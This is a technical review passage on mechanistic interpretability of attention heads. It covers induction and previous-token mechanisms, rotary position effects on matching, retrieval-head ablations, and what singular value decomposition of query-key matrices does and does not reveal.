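Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second kind of induction, which they call pointer arithmetic, in GPT-2. In the text A B … A, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position vector. The induction head uses this copy as its query, through Q-composition, and shifts it forward one position to match the position of B. This method does not require a previous-token head because B does not need to hold a copy of A.

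The induction head then only has to shift one step from the copied position, and the rank of that shift depends on how the model encodes position. With 16 of the faster rotary frequencies, a shift over 1,024 positions has rank 32 and a logit of about 45. Matching random token codes against 1,000 competitors takes about 23 dimensions at a logit of 23, so the two methods need a similar number of dimensions at moderate logits. Pointer arithmetic still requires token matching, however, because the earlier head has to find the first A.

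GPT-2's position vectors do not seem well suited to pointing to B by its exact position, because they change smoothly from one position to the next. GPT-2's early previous-token heads appear to get around this smoothness by favouring later positions and relying on the causal mask. The mask can't help a pointer to B, because the positions on both sides of B are visible. In one prompt, GPT-2 also still copied after Yedidia averaged the position vectors in groups of ten. Copying in that prompt therefore did not depend on an exact pointer made from the original vectors, although the model could have used position information rebuilt by earlier layers.

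Olsson and colleagues describe pointer arithmetic in one paragraph and give no measurements, so it is unclear how much of GPT-2's copying uses it. The mechanism also requires position information in the residual stream. Rotary models do not add this information directly, though later layers might reconstruct some of it.

### Matching under rotation

Rotary position embeddings help a previous-token head, whose target is always one token back, but they make matching harder for an induction head, which has to recognise the same token at any distance. If the query and key are perfectly aligned in a pair of coordinates before rotation, rotation multiplies that pair's contribution to the logit by cos(frequency × distance). The table shows this factor.

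| Frequency, in radians per token | 10 tokens back | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.84 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | −0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.84 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A fast pair raises the match score at some distances and lowers it at others, so only slow pairs are reliable, which reduces the number of useful dimensions in a head. The next table gives the number of dimensions, out of 128, that keep at least half their contribution at every distance up to a limit. The base sets how slow the slowest frequencies are.

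| Rotary base | Example | Up to 1,024 tokens | Up to 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Llama-2-7B | 32 | 12 |
| 500,000 | Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 46 |
| 1,000,000 | Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 50 |

For 4,096 competitors, the rule of thumb for random codes gives about 26 dimensions. The models with higher bases have enough slow dimensions for this, but Llama-2-7B does not. It could compensate with larger logits, better-spaced codes or several heads that cover different distances.

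Wu and colleagues also predict that long-range heads use slow frequencies, but their reason is that these frequencies distinguish between long distances. A token match would ideally not depend on distance.

Song and colleagues computed their diagonal scores without the rotation. In their small model, they repeated the measurement with the rotation at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens and found similar results. Those distances are too short to test the slow drift that matters in long texts.

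### Evidence from retrieval heads

The best evidence on which frequencies trained models use for long-range matching comes from retrieval heads. In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) first trained a single attention layer to find stored items by their keys. With RoPE, the layer learned small weights for the fastest-rotating dimensions, and removing those dimensions barely affected its loss. Without RoPE, the weights showed no such pattern.

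They then removed dimensions from the retrieval heads of three language models. The models had to answer each question using 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Model | All 128 dimensions | Without the fastest 32 | Without the slowest 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 53.4% | 15.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.7% | 56.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 56.5% | 0.6% |

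In two of the models, accuracy depended on how far the answer was from the question. With its 16 slowest dimensions removed, Llama was 14% accurate when the answer was in the first document and 52% accurate when it was in the last, closest to the question. The difference was smaller in OLMo and absent in Qwen, so distance cannot be the whole explanation, at least for Qwen.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* repeated the experiment with random dimensions as a control. Removing the 16 slowest dimensions from each of OLMo's top 30 retrieval heads caused the mild loss reported in the previous section, while removing the 16 fastest had no effect. The difference in effect between removing the slowest dimensions and removing random ones was largest at 32 dimensions per head.

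| Dimensions removed | Recall without the slowest | Recall without random ones |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

Retrieval in OLMo therefore depends on a small fraction of each head's dimensions, as matching under rotation would require. Removing the slowest dimensions also lowered recall in the other four models tested, once the edit was applied to half of their retrieval heads. However, the paper stresses that retrieval heads are not necessarily induction heads, because it selects them by their attention to a planted fact, not by their behaviour on repeated tokens.

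Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, selected heads with a test closer to induction. They put the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and looked for heads that attended from the later copy to the earlier one. This test finds induction heads, but it also picks up heads that attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it.

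For each selected head, Zhou and colleagues trained a projection that reduced the queries and keys to 16 dimensions before rotation. These projections found more than 90% of the relevant tokens. In a search for a single fact among about 32,000 tokens, one layer of a Qwen3 model kept an average of 469, which received over 95% of the attention. The full head then calculated the final weights. Sixteen unrotated dimensions can therefore narrow a search to about one token in 70, but this doesn't show that they could produce sharp attention on their own.

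None of these experiments provides direct evidence, which would require removing slow and fast dimensions from heads that pass the repeated-token test and measuring those heads' attention at different distances.

### Compressed keys and values

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced to save memory, partly avoids the problem of rotation. Each layer compresses the residual vector into a shorter one, and all its heads compute their values and the unrotated part of their keys from that shorter vector. The layer rotates only a separate part of each key, so a head can match tokens using the unrotated part.

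S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, studied a small model of this kind with 24 layers of eight heads. Each head had 48 unrotated dimensions and 16 rotary ones, and the compressed vector had 128 numbers. They found five induction heads among the 192, all in layer 12. They place the previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5, though their list of the strongest also includes L10H6, with a score of 0.953.

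S and colleagues suggest that induction heads are concentrated in one layer because they share the compressed vector. Falcon-7B offers some support, since its heads share keys and its ten selected induction heads are also in a single layer. In GPT-2, each head has its own keys, and the ten selected heads are spread over layers 5 to 9. But both lists include only selected heads, and the models differ in many other ways.

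The five heads' induction scores were also low, between 0.19 and 0.25. S and colleagues measured them on children's stories rather than repeated random tokens, so the scores can't be compared with those of Olsson and colleagues. S and colleagues trained only one model, with 114 million parameters, and had no standard model trained on the same data to compare it with.

They also tested how well a simple linear classifier could identify the current token from the compressed vector. In layer 12, it was correct 73% of the time, compared with 97% when it used the full residual stream. They did not test whether it could identify the previous token, which is the information an induction head's key needs. The compressed vector may therefore carry information from previous-token heads to induction heads in this model, but the experiment does not establish that.

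## What does the singular value decomposition of the query-key matrix show, and what does it miss?

The singular value decomposition (SVD) of a query-key matrix shows which directions of the residual stream a head compares and how much its weights amplify each comparison. Researchers have used it to trace signals between heads in GPT-2 and to separate several functions within one head. But a head that attends to the previous token can have the same singular values as one that attends to the current token. The largest singular value can also belong to a direction that has no effect on attention.

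### A logit as a sum of terms

The SVD writes the query-key matrix as a sum of rank-one terms, at most 64 of them in a GPT-2 head. Each term has a query direction u, a key direction v and a singular value σ. If x is the residual vector of the attending position and y is that of a position it can attend to, the logit is

σ₁(x · u₁)(v₁ · y) + σ₂(x · u₂)(v₂ · y) + …

A term is large only if x extends along its query direction and y extends along the key direction paired with it.

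The singular value decomposition of the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) has two terms. The first has a singular value of 3 and multiplies the first coordinate of x by the second coordinate of y. The second has a singular value of 1 and multiplies the second coordinate of x by the first coordinate of y. The table shows the logits when x is (1, 4).

| Position | y | Term with σ = 3 | Term with σ = 1 | Logit |
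|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| B | (0, 2) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A gets over 99% of the attention, although the term with the larger singular value favours B.

### Channels between heads

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) used the SVD to study how heads in GPT-2 small communicate. The main test was indirect object identification, in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that a mover head, L9H9, copies a name from the text, and that several inhibition heads make L9H9 attend less to the repeated name.

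Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for links between heads, which divides the norm of the product of two heads' matrices by the product of their norms. For whole heads in GPT-2, this score did not reliably separate known partners from random heads. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each inhibition head's OV circuit into its rank-one terms and scored each term against L9H9's query-key matrix. In L8H6, one term scored five standard deviations above the average. Removing the best-scoring term from a single inhibition head usually weakened L9H9's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%. The signal from L3H0, a duplicate-token head, reaches the inhibition heads mainly through two terms.

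These terms did not have the largest singular values. The preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in attention, averaged about 0.7 in the full model. It fell to about 0.3 when each inhibition head kept only its best-scoring term, and to 0.04 when each kept only the term with its largest singular value.

Merullo and colleagues did not find a narrow channel between previous-token and induction heads with this method. When they scored the terms of the previous-token head L4H11 against the induction head L5H5, no term stood out.

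### A few terms per attention decision

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied the SVD to the query-key matrices themselves. They ran GPT-2 small on 256 prompts for one task and selected cases where a head gave more than half its attention to a single token other than the first. For each case, they split the logit into its 64 terms, treated the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less as noise, and counted the rest.

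The number of terms was typically 20 or fewer, and often only two or three. It was similarly low on excerpts of general text. L4H11 mainly used one term, while L3H0, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, used many. Franco and Crovella suggest that detecting an adjacent token takes only one direction, whereas detecting an identical token takes most of the directions.

The result for L4H11 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it explains the size of a logit, not how far that logit exceeds the others in the row. A term that raises every logit in the row equally would also count as part of the explanation. Franco and Crovella addressed this in a later paper, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025). Their poster for that paper, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines relative attention as a token's logit minus the average logit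 of the other tokens. This difference splits into the same terms as the logit, and it is positive whenever a token gets more than an equal share of attention.

A token can still have high relative attention when another token's logit is nearly as large, because the comparison is with an average. If one logit is 10, another is 9.9 and the other 98 are zero, the first token has a relative attention of 9.9 but gets only 52% of the attention weight.

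### Several functions in one head

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) asked how many singular directions GPT-2 small needs for a whole task. They decomposed the query-key matrices, the OV circuits and the feed-forward weights, and gave every direction a learned multiplier between 0 and 1. Training pushed as many multipliers as possible towards zero while keeping the model's predictions close to the original.

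| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Comparing numbers | 95.2% | – | – | 0.33 |
| Choosing a pronoun | 96.8% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The few remaining directions preserved most of the behaviour in two tasks, but the low exact match for comparing numbers suggests that they did not preserve much of it in that task. The selected directions reproduced the model's predictions better than the same number of directions with the largest singular values.

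Within L9H6, another mover head, Ahmad and colleagues found directions with different roles. One responds positively to names (3.52 on average) and negatively to action words (−4.44). Another responds strongly to names, often more at their first mention. The strongest direction responds 20 to 25 times as much to the first token of the text as to any other. These measurements show which tokens each direction responds to, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established what each direction causes.

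In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended this view to ten models with up to about 32 billion parameters. They describe a head as a gated channel that passes information between two tokens only if the tokens match a pair of query and key directions and the attended token also has a component along one of the OV circuit's input directions.

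### When singular vectors match features

All these studies assume that singular vectors line up with features, the directions in which a model represents particular properties of a token. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested this in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), using a small model whose features they could observe. The model learned to store features as vectors while its single attention head learned to respond to chosen pairs of them. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 chosen pairs, every chosen feature lined up with its own singular vector.

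They also proved that when the head responds to a single pair, alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions and approximate if they are spread nearly evenly. When there were more pairs than head dimensions, the weakest pairs shared the last singular vector, so the head could not distinguish them.

Features are not directly observable in a language model, so their alignment with the singular vectors was tested indirectly. If they align, a few terms of the decomposition should account for most of a token's relative attention. In Pythia-160M, on one indirect-object prompt, one to four terms were typically enough. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values unchanged removed this pattern. The largest contributions often came from the terms with the smallest singular values.

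The count can be misleading, though, because it stops as soon as the chosen terms reach the total. In two of the three Pythia induction heads, individual terms reached several hundred, both positive and negative. If the terms were 600, −400 and −190, the total would be 10 and the count would be one, but removing the other two terms would raise the logit to 600. The previous-token head's terms ranged only from about −2 to 10, so its low count is more convincing.

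### Equal strengths leave the directions undefined

In the small model, the 20 pairs had different target strengths, from 26 down to 7. These differences matter because an SVD can identify individual directions only if their singular values differ. An ideal matching head treats all tokens equally, so its singular values are all the same and an SVD cannot identify its individual directions.

Suppose a head matches each of two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), with itself at a strength of 10. Its query-key matrix is 10 times the identity. One valid SVD uses A and B as its directions, and the match of A with A comes from a single term of 10. Another uses (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2, and the same match comes from two terms of 5. In a 64-dimensional head with a match strength of 16, an arbitrary choice of directions would typically spread the match over all 64 terms, averaging 0.25 each.

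Slight noise is enough to decide which directions the SVD returns.

| Matrix rows | Singular values | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| (10.1, 0) and (0, 9.9) | 10.1, 9.9 | A and B |
| (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) | 10.1, 9.9 | (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 |

The two matrices give almost the same logits, so it would be a mistake to describe the first head as having an "A detector" and the second as having an "A or B detector". The subspace the directions span is well defined because its singular values are well above zero, while those outside it are zero. Song and colleagues could therefore test a shared bridge subspace without interpreting its individual directions. This may also explain why L3H0 used so many terms, and why Merullo and colleagues found no dominant term between L4H11 and L5H5.

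### A rotation hides its angle

Rotations cause the same problem in previous-token heads. In the sinusoidal construction, each frequency contributes a block that rotates a pair of coordinates and scales them by a strength A. A rotation does not change lengths, so both of the block's singular values are A whatever the angle. The table shows this for a frequency of 1 radian per token.

| Head attends to | Singular values | Eigenvalue angles | Turn from key to query direction |
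|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | A, A | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Previous token | A, A | 1, −1 | 1 |
| Two tokens back | A, A | 2, −2 | 2 |
| Next token | A, A | 1, −1 | −1 |

With 16 frequencies of equal strength, all four heads would have the same 32 singular values.

The eigenvalues of a rotation are complex numbers whose angles equal the angle of rotation, so they give the size of the shift. They come in pairs with opposite angles, so they don't show whether the shift is backwards or forwards. Comparing each key direction with its query direction does show this, because in the previous-token head the query direction is always one radian ahead. The individual directions are arbitrary here too, but the one-radian turn between them is fixed.

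The same comparison could test how GPT-2's early heads find the previous token. On a circle of 1,024 positions, a head that points directly at the previous position rotates the position vector by 0.006 radians, while one that uses Yedidia's tangent rotates it by 1.57 radians (a quarter circle). The two heads can have identical singular values. Singular values also cannot distinguish a head that attends to matching tokens from one that avoids them, because reversing the sign of a matrix changes its eigenvalues from positive to negative but leaves its singular values unchanged.

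Eigenvalues are informative only if the queries and keys use the same coordinates. In the earlier eight-coordinate induction example, the queries came from the first four coordinates and the keys from the last four. That query-key matrix has four singular values of 10, but all its eigenvalues are zero. Multiplying it by the previous-token head's OV circuit puts the queries and keys in the same coordinates and gives four eigenvalues of 10.

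### One matrix cannot describe a rotary head

With RoPE, two heads can have identical query-key matrices before rotation and still attend to different positions. Suppose all tokens share one query and one key, and each head has a single frequency of 1 radian per token. In the first head, the key is 1 radian ahead of the query and the strength is 10. In the second, the query and key are aligned and the strength is 5.4. Before rotation, both heads give every pair of tokens a logit of 5.4, because 10 times the cosine of 1 radian is 5.4. The table shows their logits after rotation.

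| Tokens back | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 5.4 | −2.2 |
| 3 | −4.2 | −5.3 |

At position 4, the first head gives 98% of its weight to the previous token, and the second gives 92% to the current token. No analysis of the unrotated product could distinguish the two heads, whether it used singular values, singular vectors or eigenvalues.

One remedy is to insert the rotation for each distance between the query and key weights and decompose the resulting matrices separately. In this example, the matrix for a distance of one has the largest singular value for the first head, and the matrix for a distance of zero has the largest for the second. (A singular value has no sign, so it is also necessary to check that the logit is positive.)

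*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single matrix and moves the rotation into the token vectors. Full-rank query weights can produce any query, so some residual vector has an unrotated query equal to the rotated one. The same holds for keys. Replacing the original vectors with these gives the correct logits, and a similar change accounts for biases. The offset then appears in the transformed vectors, not in the matrix, so finding it still requires running the model on text.

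### Large terms that softmax ignores

Adding the same constant to every logit in a row does not change the softmax output, but it can change the SVD. For example, the rotary previous-token head with 16 equally weighted frequencies has a largest logit of 45 over 1,024 positions. Its logit matrix has 32 singular values of similar size, so its effective rank at 95% of the squared Frobenius norm is about 30. Adding 45 to every logit leaves the attention pattern unchanged but creates a component that holds 97% of the squared norm, which reduces the effective rank to one.

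Subtracting each row's mean before the SVD removes this component. In *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026), Lee compares taking that mean over the visible positions with taking it over all positions. The second is more convenient because it produces a full square matrix, but almost half the entries in that matrix are logits for future positions, which the causal mask removes. In heads like GPT-2's early previous-token heads, where later positions score higher, the SVD would partly describe large logits that never affect attention.

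Centring also leaves attention sinks in place. In one Llama-3.2-1B head, Lee found that the first token's logit averaged 6.1 above the mean of the visible positions, compared with 1.5 for the current token. A sink raises the logits in the same column for every row, so it isn't evidence for or against a shift.

### Weights allow more than texts use

The singular values of the weights also don't depend on which residual vectors occur. Suppose a head has two directions, with singular values of 10 and 1. If the residual vectors on both the query and key sides extend by 0.1 along the first direction and by 5 along the second, the two directions contribute 0.1 and 25 to the query-key dot product, so the direction with the smaller singular value contributes 250 times as much.

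In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Lee measured this difference in five models on 256-token passages from five books. The table gives the number of components that hold 90% of the squared size in the median head.

| Model | Head dimension | Query-key weights | Centred logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
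| Qwen2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

The weights therefore allow many more kinds of comparison than a typical passage uses. For the four rotary models, only the logit figures include the rotation. This difference probably does not explain the contrast between the weight and logit figures, because rotation tends to raise the rank of the logits.

These measurements show how many components each text needs, but not whether different texts need different ones. They therefore do not establish Lee's conclusion that only a projection that changes with each text could compress the keys effectively. A fixed projection could work if texts share the same directions, and the success of Zhou and colleagues' fixed 16-dimensional projections suggests that in some heads they do.

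### Does a sharp shift survive truncation?

Lee also bounds how much the attention weights can change when the SVD of the centred logits is truncated to its strongest components. The bound assumes delocalisation, meaning that no singular vector is concentrated on a few positions. Specifically, in a text of L tokens, each position accounts for at most C/√L of a singular vector's squared length, where C is a constant.

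1. Under this condition, dropping components changes any logit by at most C/√L times the sum of the dropped singular values.
2. If no logit in a row changes by more than some amount, the total change in the row's attention weights is at most that amount.

A sharp shift can easily satisfy the condition, so delocalised singular vectors are not evidence of diffuse attention. In the rotary previous-token head, the singular vectors are approximately sine and cosine waves, and no position holds more than about 2/L of a wave's squared length. For 256 tokens, C is then only about 0.125. The attention is still sharp because the waves all peak together at the target and mostly cancel elsewhere.

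For a head with one axis per position, the condition is ambiguous because all the singular values of the head's uncentred logits are equal. The singular vectors can therefore be chosen as waves, which give a C of 0.125, or as single positions, which give a C of 16. Centring the rows hardly changes this.

The measured values of C are not very restrictive either. At 256 tokens, C cannot exceed 16, because one position can hold at most all of a vector's squared length. Lee reports medians of 2.5 to 5.6 and a maximum of 14, at which one position held 88% of a vector's squared length. These figures cover only the key side, but the proof needs the condition on both sides.

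With these values, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Suppose the centred logits have a root-mean-square size of 1, and 20 components leave out 2% of their squared size, as Lee reports. The dropped singular values then add up to at least 36. Even with C at 2.5, the bound is at least 5.7, while the total change in a row cannot exceed 2. If the logits keep their typical size as texts get longer, the singular values grow in proportion to length and the bound grows as the square root of length, although Lee writes that it shrinks.

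In a companion paper, Lee tries to derive delocalisation from the keys having similar lengths, but the proof contains an error. Lee concludes that a measure of concentration approaches zero in long texts, but the paper defines this measure so that its lowest possible value is 1, for a perfectly even vector. The proof divides by the text length once too often. Without the extra division, the upper bound for a 64-dimensional head with typical values from the paper is nearly a billion, which is too high to be useful. The measurements are better evidence of delocalisation, since the averages for 16 models were between 2.85 and 3.63, close to the value of 3 for random vectors.

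### Checking what the spectrum leaves out

An SVD of the actual queries and keys shows which directions real inputs use. Cheng and colleagues used such a test to find that queries and keys were nearly constant, which the weights alone would not have revealed. Whether to subtract the average key before the SVD depends on whether the model uses RoPE. Without RoPE, the average key has no effect on attention, just like a key bias, so it is right to subtract it. With RoPE, the average key can produce the whole shift, so it must be kept until after the rotation.

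Testing whether the discarded components matter requires applying softmax after truncation. In Lee's five models, keeping only ten components changes the attention weights substantially. The table shows the total change in a row's weights when 10, 20 or 40 components are kept. Half of this total is the share of attention that moves to other positions.

| Components kept | Average row | Worst row |
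|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31–0.46 | 0.90–1.31 |
| 20 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.52–0.84 |
| 40 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.16–0.39 |

Even with 20 components, at least a quarter of the attention in the worst row moves. These figures are medians over all heads, and Lee does not report previous-token or induction heads separately.

Such heads need their own test because a truncation can keep almost all of the logits' squared size and still change which token gets the most attention. Take a simplified early GPT-2 head on 256 distinct tokens, in which the logit rises by 2 per position, with 6 subtracted at the current token. The slope accounts for about 99.999% of the squared size of the centred logits. In a long text, the previous token gets 85% of the attention with the full logits, but only 12% with the slope alone, when the current token gets 86%.

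In the rotary head with 16 equally weighted frequencies, any four account for a quarter of the query-key matrix's squared size. Removing the four slowest lowers the weight on the previous token only from 99.0% to 98.9%, while removing the four fastest lowers it to 73%. The singular values are nearly equal, so they can't be used to choose which frequencies to keep.

Interventions in the running model test whether a direction affects the model's behavior. Franco and Crovella (2024) removed the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the directions a later head was using. This usually made GPT-2 worse at naming the indirect object, and doubling that part usually made it better. The edits were small, and the residual vectors before and after generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999. As a control, they made the same edits along randomly chosen singular directions that the later head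 was not using.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues' method, ACC++, combines intervention with softmax. It splits every earlier component's output along each singular direction of a head. It then removes these parts one at a time, starting with those that contribute most and recalculating the attention weights each time, until the chosen token's weight falls below a threshold. Because the method uses the real softmax, it avoids averaging over competitors. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, it reduced the average number of links in a traced circuit from 639 to 154. Most of the messages it found used only one singular direction.

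These experiments explain where a head attends in individual cases, mostly in short prompts of a few fixed types. A previous-token head has to attend to a different position in every row, and a direction that explains one row may not explain the next. None of these studies reports a direct test, which would restrict L4H11's query-key matrix to the one direction it mainly uses and measure how much attention still falls on the previous token across ordinary texts.
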